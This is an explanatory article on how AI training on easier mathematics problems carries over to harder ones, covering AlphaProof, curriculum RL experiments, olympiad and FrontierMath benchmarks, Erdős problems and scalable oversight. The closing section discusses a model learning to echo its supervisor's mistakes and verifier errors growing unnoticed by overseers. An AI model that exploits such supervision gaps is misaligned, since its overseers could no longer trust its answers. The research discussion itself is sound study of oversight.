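| Round | No filter | Filter stays at 80% | Filter weakens |
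|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 16.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 1.4% | 12.1% |

In this example, the errors eventually level off if a filter removes at least 37% of the wrong answers in every round, but they keep growing if it removes less than that.

Real models don't have a fixed factor like 1.4. Lee and colleagues added wrong labels in rounds 5 and 20 of the backwards addition task, then ran the loop for five more rounds. Accuracy held up until the errors passed a threshold, then crashed. The threshold was higher in round 20. The model also memorised individual mistakes. Its accuracy on 19-digit sums it had once got wrong fell with further training, though it could still progress to longer sums.

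The kind of error also mattered. Replacing an answer with a random number did less harm than dropping a digit or changing one of the last digits by 1, which are the mistakes the model tends to make by itself. Voting can miss these more harmful errors because copies of a model may well share a systematic mistake, though they are unlikely to agree on a random one. In the hallway problem described earlier, the most common answer was wrong because so many solutions ignored the units.

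Checking the solution directly can avoid this problem. In the maze task, a program can confirm that every move follows an open path and that the last one reaches the goal. Checking the moves worked much better than checking only the end point. The vote did about as well as the full check, so shared errors were apparently rare in this task.

### Training on variants of one hard problem

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, applies a similar loop to olympiad problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's main training used about 80 million formal problems, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. When a new problem is too hard for the trained system, the system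 is trained further on variants of that problem.

A Gemini language model writes the variants, guided by 791 example pairs. Some are simpler cases of the target, while others are generalisations, analogous problems or lemmas that might help in a proof. The model builds more variants from the promising ones until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the target and all its variants, and trains only on attempts that Lean accepts. False variants do no harm, because valid disproofs are also useful for training.

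The system prioritizes variants that it has solved in some recent attempts but not in others, and spends less time on those it always or never solves. As the copy improves, harder variants begin to meet this condition, so the training becomes more difficult without anyone having to sort the variants by difficulty.

The researchers tested the method on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

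| Method | Average computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a proof | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for a proof | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The system solved about 38 more IMO problems after training on variants than with the longer search, but the training used up to 1,000 times as much computing time. From 2 minutes to 12 hours, search gained about 4 points on the IMO set for every tenfold increase in time. At that rate, it would have reached about 52% at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, only slightly below the results with variants. The same calculation for the Putnam set gives 48% and 53%, one above and one below the actual results. Search may well level off before then, and Hubert and colleagues report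 that variants often unlock problems that more search cannot. Still, we can't tell from these averages alone how much of the benefit came from the intermediate problems and how much from the extra computing.

The gains were also uneven across subjects. After training on variants, AlphaProof solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in the IMO set, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. One reason may be a shortage of good easier problems. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the model that translated problems into Lean correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. A mistranslated problem is still a valid formal problem, but training on it may teach AlphaProof little about the subject.

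*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a later DeepMind system that also uses Lean. In its basic agent, a general language model drafts a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages.

### How far each step should go

AlphaProof concentrates on problems that it solves some of the time, which still leaves a wide choice of difficulty. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested narrower bands using GRPO on GSM8K, with groups of eight attempts. Their medium band contains problems that the model currently gets right in three to five of the eight. The next band requires two to four successes, and the hardest one to three. In the staged version, the model starts with easier problems and moves up a band whenever its progress stalls. The scores are averages over three random seeds:

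| Training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| GRPO in a fixed order, easiest first | 65.2% |
| Medium band throughout | 64.5% |
| Staged, ending one band above medium | 65.9% |
| Staged, ending two bands above medium | 64.1% |

Moving one band above medium raised the score in all three runs, and moving up again lowered it in all three. Vanishing reward can't explain the drop, because even the hardest band includes only groups with at least one success. But the evidence that the harder problems caused it is weak. The researchers used a separate set of problems to choose the best point in the fourth band, then trained for 100 more updates in the fifth. In two of the three runs, training past that point in the fourth band also lowered the score on the separate set, by 9 to 12 points. Some of the drop in the fifth band may therefore come from training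 for too long.

The differences are also small. The 1.4-point lead over medium difficulty is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, and the lead over the fixed order was only three problems in one run and five in another. The comparison does favour the other methods, because it uses the best test-set score each reached at any point. All the results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one dataset of school problems, so they can't establish the best step size for mathematics in general.

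In the study, only 56 of the 270 problems in the medium band at the start of an ordinary GRPO run were still in it at the end, which is a better reason to keep measuring difficulty during training. Difficulty levels based on the model's initial success rates soon become inaccurate, although training in that fixed order still worked fairly well.

### Missing rungs

Intermediate levels matter most when the model cannot solve any of the hard problems at first. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model as Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. They sorted the puzzles by the length of the solution into trivial, easy, medium and hard ones, and kept a still harder level for testing only:

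| Training puzzles | Easy | Hard | Harder than any in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium and hard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All four levels, mixed | 100% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| All four, one level at a time | 100% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| All four, with a gradual shift to harder ones | 100% | 32.9% | 7.3% |

Without the trivial puzzles, the model never solved a hard one. This result fits the vanishing-reward account and helps explain why the order of training made no consistent difference in the arithmetic experiments by Mordig and colleagues. Their models could solve some of the longest training problems from the start, so no level was too hard for them to begin learning.

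The schedule needs careful tuning. The 32.9% came from the best of three versions of the gradual shift, and the other two reached 10.5% and 2.0%, below the simple mixture's 21.1%. A second table in the paper lists the mixture at 26.3%, which would roughly halve the best schedule's advantage. On puzzles one level above the training set, the best schedule reached only 7.3%.

On MATH, where the model could already solve some problems at every level, the best schedules beat the mixture by only 2 to 3 points on the two hardest levels. Including easier problems in training mattered much more. Before training, the model solved 8.2% of level 5 problems. Training only on level 5 lowered this to 3.7%, while training on a mixture of levels 1 to 4 raised it to 25.7%. Some of that gain is probably from the model learning how to present an answer, since its score on level 1 also rose, from 40.1% to 87.2%.

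Parashar and colleagues also derive a condition under which training on successive levels saves data. In their three-level example, each level needs about half as many samples as the next, and the two lower levels together need 77% as many as the last. Training on all three saves data only if learning the last level directly would take more than 1.77 times as many samples as learning it after the others. They suggest 1.8 as a realistic figure, which would make the saving less than 2%. If the model can't learn the last level directly, as in Blocksworld, the saving is far larger.

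### Forgetting the lower levels

Moving to harder levels can also weaken skills from earlier ones. When the Blocksworld model trained on one level at a time, it ended up scoring 46% on the trivial puzzles, compared with 98% after training on the mixture. Losses like this can hold back later progress if harder problems contain the easier ones as steps.

The losses were much smaller in Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*. They trained three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on successive levels of GSM8K, MATH and a set of Chinese school problems. They measured accuracy on each level just after the model had trained on it and again at the end of training. On average, the models lost between 0.5% and 2.4% of their earlier accuracy. One model solved a simple MATH problem after training on level 1,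 but after level 4 it wrongly used a method for problems about sums, which had become more common in its training.

Adding 100 random problems from the previous level made the forgetting worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier levels prevented forgetting in all nine, and accuracy on those levels rose slightly by the end. Lee and colleagues protected old skills more simply, by taking half of the examples in every round from earlier data.

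Yang and colleagues also give a proof that some forgetting is unavoidable if each level has a single best setting of the weights and these settings differ. Their results suggest that these assumptions are too pessimistic for large models, where training seems able to find settings that suit several levels at once.

### What the method requires

Crossing a wide gap in steps requires problems at every intermediate level of difficulty. A program can make a sum slightly harder by adding one digit, but nobody has an equally fine scale of difficulty for ordinary mathematics. AlphaProof gets around this by generating a huge number of variants of the target problem and testing which ones it can solve. This works only if some of the variants are harder than the problems it can already solve and easier than the target.

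The model must also solve some problems at the next level. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on multiplication without written steps could not reliably handle even slightly longer numbers, so the loop had no reliable solutions to train on. The same could happen when the next level requires a new idea. Most of their tasks require only more of the same steps, so going from 16 to 100 digits is weak evidence that a loop could go from school problems to olympiad proofs. AlphaProof's results are more relevant, but its main training had already included problems up to olympiad level.

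Finally, the check has to stay reliable at every level of difficulty. Lean applies the same standard of proof at each level, and the answer keys for GSM8K and MATH serve the same purpose. For informal proofs without a key, the loop would depend on a trained verifier, and verifiers miss more errors as problems get harder and solvers get stronger. This decline could be hard to notice. In the example above, the weakening filter removes too few errors by the sixth round to stop their growth, but only 3% of the model's answers are wrong at that point. A supervisor who tested a sample would see little sign of trouble until several levels later.

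## Olympiad proofs and research mathematics

The leading AI systems attempt a much wider range of problems than any training experiment covers, from school exercises to open research questions. Their makers publish scores at each level but seldom say how hard the training problems were. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate gain or recovery, which require scores from untrained and hard-trained versions of the same model. The published scores still set limits on transfer. If a system fails at some level, its training on easy and hard problems combined was not enough to reach that level. If it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it cannot have copied the solution from its training data. These limits are loose, because a high score on olympiad problems may come from training on olympiad problems rather than from transfer.

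### From final answers to full proofs

Olympiad graders give each proof up to seven points and deduct points for gaps. In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%, including DeepSeek-R1, which gets about three-quarters of AIME questions right when only the final answer is graded.

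Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google each earned 35 of the 42 points at the 2025 IMO, the minimum for a gold medal. Both received full marks on five problems and failed the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that its system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's. Neither company disclosed the difficulty of its training problems.

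Publicly available models were less reliable. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade a collection of olympiad-level solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Errors usually appeared after a few correct steps.

Luong and colleagues published IMO-ProofBench, a standard test of olympiad proofs, in November 2025. It has a basic and an advanced half, each with 30 problems worth seven points. A companion test, AnswerBench, uses olympiad problems with short answers, so researchers can compare the two kinds of marking. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for several models of similar size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 78.0% on AnswerBench and 7.1% on the advanced proofs, while the paper's own model, SU-01, scored 77.5% and 38.1%.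 The gap between answers and proofs therefore depends heavily on what a model's training rewarded, and a final-answer score is a poor guide to how well a model writes proofs. This may be because models can reach right answers through flawed steps, which experts found behind half of the right answers in Omni-MATH.

The strongest models in that comparison, from spring 2026, were GPT-5.5, which scored 96.7% on the basic half and 64.8% on the advanced half, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 95.2% and 50.0%. In log odds, the drop from basic to advanced is 2.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Gemini, compared with 2.1 for Qwen and 1.7 for SU-01. The larger models did better on both halves, but their drop was no smaller. The scores are shares of points, including partial credit, so log odds are only a rough guide.

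### A gold-level model with known training data

SU-01 is a useful case because its makers describe what went into it. They started from P1-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them at a time. P1 already did well on problems with checkable answers. They then trained it in three stages:

| Stage | Training material | AnswerBench | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
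|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 69.3% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 338,000 examples written by a stronger model | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Reward for right answers | 8,967 problems with checkable answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Reward for sound proofs | The same problems and 16,287 without checkable answers | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The mathematics problems in the imitation stage came from olympiad collections, competition training books, problem-solving forums and the harder part of DeepMath. The stage also included science, programming and general instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote the solutions, and for the mathematics problems it also wrote checks of its solutions and corrections of the faults it found. The team used similar mathematical sources for the two reinforcement learning stages, added physics problems, and removed any problem that was too easy or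 too hard for the current model.

Imitation made the model worse at finding answers but better at writing proofs. In log odds, the gain on proofs was about 1.0 on both the basic and advanced halves, as a uniform shift in ability would produce, although in points it was 23.8 on the basic half and only 8.6 on the advanced half. Rewarding right answers then added 0.9 in log odds on the basic proofs and 0.7 on the advanced ones, even though the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument. Skill at finding answers evidently carried over to proofs once the model had learned to write them.

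The last stage, by contrast, added one point on the basic proofs and 27 on the advanced ones, out of 210 available in each half. The basic score still had room to rise, so a ceiling does not explain the difference. In this stage, a verifier, DeepSeekMath-V2, read each mathematical solution in full and passed or failed it. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to this new reward together with two ways of getting more out of hard problems. When fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, the team turned the failed ones into repair exercises. When exactly one of the eight attempts passed, the team stored it and mixed it into later batches until the model could solve the problem at least half the time. This keeps a rare success from being lost after one update, which matters most when problems are almost too hard to earn any reward. The team introduced all these changes together, so their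 separate effects cannot be determined from the stage scores.

SU-01 trained on olympiad-level problems at every stage, so its results don't measure easy-to-hard transfer. They are closer to the hard-trained score in the SGR formula. Getting the easy-trained score would require running the same three stages on problems no harder than the AIME, which looks feasible because reinforcement learning took only 200 steps. The teacher in that experiment would have to be no better than SU-01's teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, because much of what SU-01 learned may have come from the teacher's skill rather than from the difficulty of the problems. SU-01 finished close to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which scored 77.6% on the basic proofs and 34.3% on the advanced ones.

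The order of the imitation examples also made a large difference. The team measured each solution's probability under the starting model and began every pass with the least probable ones. In trial runs on a different mixture, this order gave 55.8% on AnswerBench, compared with 39.5% for random order and 24.3% for starting with the most probable solutions. Starting with the least probable solutions reverses the usual easy-first curriculum, but the result is weak evidence about mathematical difficulty, since a solution may be improbable only because it is written in an unfamiliar style.

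### Proofs that the model checks and repairs

SU-01 reached gold level only with extra compute at test time. It wrote a proof, then repeatedly looked for faults and revised it until it consistently passed the model's own checks. On the 2026 USAMO, a typical first draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 29,000. This procedure raised the ProofBench scores to 91.0% on the basic half and 49.5% on the advanced half.

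| Contest | One attempt | With checking and repair | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 21 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 15 | 35 | 25 |

Human experts graded the repaired proofs and an automatic grader marked the single attempts, so the change of grader could explain some of the rise. The USAMO result is more impressive because the contest took place after both the starting model and its teacher were released, and because 35 points equalled the best score among 340 human competitors, whose median was 6.

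Across the two contests, the repaired proofs earned full marks on ten problems and zero on the other two. This pattern fits the view that a model either has the necessary idea or lacks it, but it could also result from the procedure, which keeps revising a proof until it looks complete. Such revision would tend to turn partial solutions into full ones even if success depended on many small steps.

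One of the two failures was problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, which OpenAI's and Google's systems had also missed. The solver must place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a 2025 × 2025 grid, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. SU-01 treated the order of the columns as irrelevant. Swapping columns does keep one uncovered square in each row and column, but it can cut a rectangle in two. The number of tiles needed therefore depends on where the uncovered squares are. It is 4,048 when they lie along the diagonal, but only 2,112 in the best arrangement.

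Li and colleagues conclude that the model does well when it can translate a problem into a rigid formal system. For example, it solved a USAMO geometry problem with complex numbers, where most contestants would chase angles. It is less reliable when a proof requires keeping track of a combinatorial structure. AlphaProof was also much weaker in combinatorics than in algebra or number theory, so a single difficulty rating for an olympiad problem leaves out the type of mathematics involved, which affects how well quite different systems perform.

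### Research-level questions with known answers

FrontierMath goes beyond olympiad material. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says a typical Tier 4 problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and nobody grades the model's reasoning.

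The difference between the tiers has closed within about a year:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once by any model, autumn 2025 | at least 57% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, original problems | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected problems | 87% | 88% |

The 57% in the top row pools many runs and comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which reports more solutions in the lower tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems before a new round of tests, in which GPT-5 Pro solved six. The best single score then rose to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro, in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and to 38% in its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's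 toughest problems*.

Tier 4 is small, so the gap for any single model is uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro's 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, and Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 (36 of 41 private problems) has a margin of about 10. The problems also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them. It dropped seven from Tier 4 but only five from the much larger set of Tiers 1 to 3. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of those seven, dropping them would alone have raised its Tier 4 score from 38% to 44%. The rise from 17% to 88% is far too large for these changes to explain.

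The newest scores leave little room to measure a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems (97.6%), so training on research-level problems could add at most one more. If Astra's training problems were all easier than research level, recovery would be close to 100%, but OpenAI does not say how hard they were.

OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If this access had inflated its models' scores, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 and 55% on the withheld problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 18% and 50%. The withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage, but there is no sign of a large one.

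Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, and in autumn 2025 Epoch AI considered 10% a conservative allowance for the share with errors. After an AI-assisted review, that figure rose to 42%. GSM8K's creators estimated its rate of serious errors at under 2%. Labels on hard problems are scarce, and evidently they are also often wrong, even when specialists prepare them with great care.

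Benchmark scores depend a lot on how answers are marked. GPT-5.5 solves about 75% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems but earns 64.8% of the points for advanced olympiad proofs, which require only school mathematics. The olympiad problems are not obviously harder, but a model can reach a FrontierMath answer by calculation, experiment or an unproved guess, and a grader deducts points for all of these in a proof.

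### Open problems and a fixed budget

An open problem has no known solution, so neither a person nor a model can have learned it beforehand. The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of which remain open. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

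*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on open Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, picked the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were open in August 2026. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (3%).

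The same model scores 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős test, a difference of about seven units in log odds. Distance from human-solved mathematics is only one possible cause. The Erdős test also requires a full formal proof instead of an answer, limits the cost of each attempt, and uses problems a mathematician selected for their difficulty. An experiment could separate some of these causes by testing models on already solved problems of similar standing under the same rules.

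Results soon improved with stronger models and larger budgets. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems. It therefore made at least partial progress on about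 9% of them.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the problems needed only one prompt. OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The 9% rate therefore reflects fairly light effort, and more attempts might solve many of the other 3,600 or so problems.

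The 4,000 matters as much as the 372 because a success rate requires both numbers. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented solutions to ten long-standing problems by an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, the ten solutions show that the system can solve problems of that kind, but not how often it does.

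### Proofs that a computer has checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used that paper's construction. Mathematicians had very little time to read the papers before then, so the small share withdrawn is almost no evidence of how many errors remain.

The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reports that about 45% of the papers in the collection, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, so their correctness doesn't depend on readers. A proof that depended on a sign error would fail that check. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors. All ten of its August results had formal versions.

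Such work had been much harder to judge earlier in the year. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems whose authors had solved them but kept the solutions private. The company noted that only expert review could establish whether the proofs were correct. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one.

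When Lean checks a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In the Erdős test, Epoch AI supplies the formal statement, and a separate program confirms that the model has proved exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Most of the statements came from a public library. For the 17 problems without one, an automatic system wrote the statements and Bloom checked each against the original. That check is worthwhile because automatic translation into Lean often went wrong for AlphaProof's combinatorics problems. Reading a statement is far easier than reading a long proof, and the effort doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

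### A ceiling or a decline

The Lean-checked results include several correct solutions to problems that specialists had seriously tried and failed to solve. Even one such solution is enough to refute the hypothesis that a model can only recombine solutions people have already found and can never get past the hardest problem in its training data. If that hypothesis were true, the model's success rate would drop to zero on problems that people had not solved.

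Open problems are not necessarily hard, however. Some stay open for decades because few people have tried them, and these may be easier than many solved problems. Problems with a record of serious attempts provide better evidence. OpenAI describes its ten August problems as of substantial interest to their fields, and there had been no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Bloom's list is also useful because he chose it before anyone knew which problems would be solved.

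Refuting a fixed ceiling leaves room for a steep decline. Under the Rasch formula, the chance of success shrinks as problems get harder but never reaches zero, so a system that attempts thousands of open problems will solve some of them. This invented example has 4,000 problems at three distances above a system's ability:

| Distance above ability | Problems | Chance of success | Expected solutions |
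|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,000 | 27% | 269 |
| 2.5 units | 1,000 | 7.6% | 76 |
| 4.5 units | 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 |

The system solves 367 problems, or 9%, which is close to the real rate in October, but its chance of success falls more than 20-fold from the nearest group to the furthest. A very different system that always solves 367 of the problems and never solves the rest would have the same total.

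Repeated attempts would distinguish the two systems. With ten independent attempts at each problem, the system in the table would solve about 1,700 of them, and the other would still solve 367. OpenAI could also group all 4,000 problems by an outside measure of difficulty, such as how long each has been open or how many papers have addressed it, and publish the success rate for each group. This would show how one model's success rate changes with difficulty on a single list of problems, which no pair of existing benchmarks shows.

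Even that curve would not show how far supervision on easy problems generalizes to harder ones. Lean can check a proof without an answer key, so a company can reward a model for formal proofs of problems that no person has solved. AlphaProof already does something close to this when it trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. A system trained this way has received feedback on hard problems, so its success on them would not count as easy-to-hard transfer.

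### How the choice of problems affects the rate

The same example shows that a success rate depends heavily on which problems are included. Removing the nearest thousand problems lowers the rate from 9% to 3%, with no change in the system. Whoever compiles the list will remove those problems if they want a demanding test, or look for more of them if they want an impressive result.

Lists can also change after a system has succeeded. Epoch AI keeps another set of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a solution. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first one that AI solved, a conjecture from a 2019 paper that its author had rated "moderately interesting" and had tried and failed several times to prove. The change log of the *FrontierMath* open-problem set records that Epoch AI later removed the conjecture as not notable enough. It had removed another problem in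 March, for a similar reason, after an AI-generated solution appeared. Both decisions may be right, but each removes a success from the count and makes the remaining problems look further beyond AI's abilities.

Requiring a checking program favours certain kinds of problem. One problem in this set is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1 and every two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find one, although a computer can check a candidate in a moment. A team of three people and Claude reported a solution in August 2026. Success on such searches might not extend to problems that need a long theoretical argument.

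The number of problems counted as solved by AI can also depend on the rule for assigning credit, especially among the hardest problems, where people are more likely to step in. Until September 2026, Epoch AI marked a problem as solved by AI only if the system had worked alone, and otherwise credited humans. It has since added a label for joint work in which AI was essential.

In December 2026, the LessWrong author djbinder used a broader list in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no more than four were resolved in any earlier year. A tendency for AI to find counterexamples, which can be quicker to check than proofs, does not explain the wave. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples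 made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The 32% is higher than OpenAI's 9%, even though famous problems should on average be harder than those on a list of 4,000. However, the December count includes every problem anyone solved over six months, with no limit on attempts, while the 9% comes from one model and mostly one prompt per problem. Famous problems also attract more attempts, and mathematicians often already know which partial results would be enough to finish the proof. Because fame reflects both interest and difficulty, the two rates cannot be plotted on one curve of transfer against difficulty gap.

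## What the decline implies for supervising work beyond human ability

People may come to depend on AI work that nobody can check, and models already solve mathematical problems that defeated specialists. Easy supervision means training a model on problems people understand, in the hope that they can then rely on it for problems they don't. The measured curves support this hope only if the decline follows the same pattern beyond the tested difficulty gaps, and if nothing changes once problems exceed human knowledge. Much of the work that needs oversight isn't mathematics, so the curves would also have to hold for other kinds of task.

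### What the researchers conclude

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought", because easy examples gave most of the benefit of hard ones in small and large models alike. To explain this, they suggest that a pretrained model may represent whether a statement is true in the same way for easy and hard statements, and that a few easy examples may be enough to make it answer from that representation. If so, the difficulty gap should hardly matter as long as the model already encodes the answer. Recovery was slightly lower in their widest test, from third-grade science to college questions, which fits this idea less well.

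Sun and colleagues call their verifier-based approach "a promising path" beyond human supervision. Their set-up provides solutions to easy problems but only the questions for hard ones. This imitates research, where many problems have known solutions and others, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, are still open. They acknowledge that they tested the approach on few datasets and that its robustness needs more study. Their results suggest it works better for selecting answers than for training stronger solvers.

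Kordi and colleagues warn that "taking shortcuts with respect to difficulty is risky" and recommend a range of difficulties in both training and test data. This is sensible advice for exam questions, but nobody can follow it for work beyond human ability, because people can't label the hardest levels. Kordi and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to fields where reliable labels are hard to obtain.

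Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it learned from their writing. If it is trained on human judgments, it may learn to give its supervisor's answer, mistakes included. The large models in their experiments had no comparable practice at imitating the small models that supervised them, so the results may make the problem look easier than it will be.

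In easy-to-hard training, no number of easy examples can teach a model whether to give the correct answer or the answer a competent person would give, because on easy problems the two are the same. They differ only on problems that people get wrong. Experiments with exam questions can't show which one the model learned, because people wrote the answer keys, and a model that merely predicted an expert's answer would get full marks.

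### Extending the curve past the data

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how much easy training would recover at twice the widest distance that Hase and colleagues tested. If college questions count as roughly grade 14, their SGR was 74% at a distance of about 6 grades and 57% at about 11. The values below for 22 grades are an illustration, not a forecast:

| Assumed shape of the decline | SGR at 22 grades |
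|---|---|
| Levels off after 11 grades | 57% |
| Same proportional loss with every grade | about 32% |
| Straight line | about 20% |
| Drops to nothing at a threshold between 11 and 22 grades | 0% |

All four curves pass through both measured points, and theory doesn't determine which is correct. Recovery would level off if ability shifts uniformly, fall towards zero if errors compound, and could follow almost any shape if the cause is missing ideas.

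Measurement error makes the forecast less reliable. On the straight line, each point of error in the 57% moves the forecast by 3.2 points, and each point in the 74% moves it by 2.2 in the opposite direction. If each value is off by up to five points, the forecast could be anywhere from −7% to 47%. The real margins are probably wider than five points, given that the SGR for high-school examples on the same college questions had a margin of 59.

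A more exact scale of difficulty does not ensure accurate extrapolation. Mordig and colleagues knew the exact number of steps in their arithmetic chains, but extrapolating from the short problems still predicted nearly three times the smaller Llama model's actual accuracy on the longest ones.

Hase and colleagues widened the gap by making the training questions easier while keeping the test at college level. A supervisor of advanced systems would instead train on the hardest problems people can label and widen the gap by making the test problems harder. These two approaches could have quite different effects even when the gaps are equally wide. For example, if training shifts ability uniformly, recovery depends on how hard the test problems are for the untrained model, not on how far below them the training problems lie.

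The grade scale also has an upper limit, because nobody can assign a grade to a problem that no school or university teaches. Twenty-two grades above third grade is grade 25, a few years past a doctorate. Burns and colleagues list reliable extrapolation of errors across many orders of magnitude as an open question.

### Scores that nobody can compute

Researchers can't calculate SGR without a hard-trained model. If a program can check the answers, they can still measure accuracy and gain and put a lower bound on recovery, but they can't do any of this when the answers can't be checked.

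Researchers have also used labels for hard problems to choose methods and models. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Sun and colleagues used labelled problems from every difficulty level to decide which version of a model to keep. A supervisor without those labels might choose a worse method or stop training at a worse time, so the published results are probably somewhat better than the same techniques would achieve in practice.

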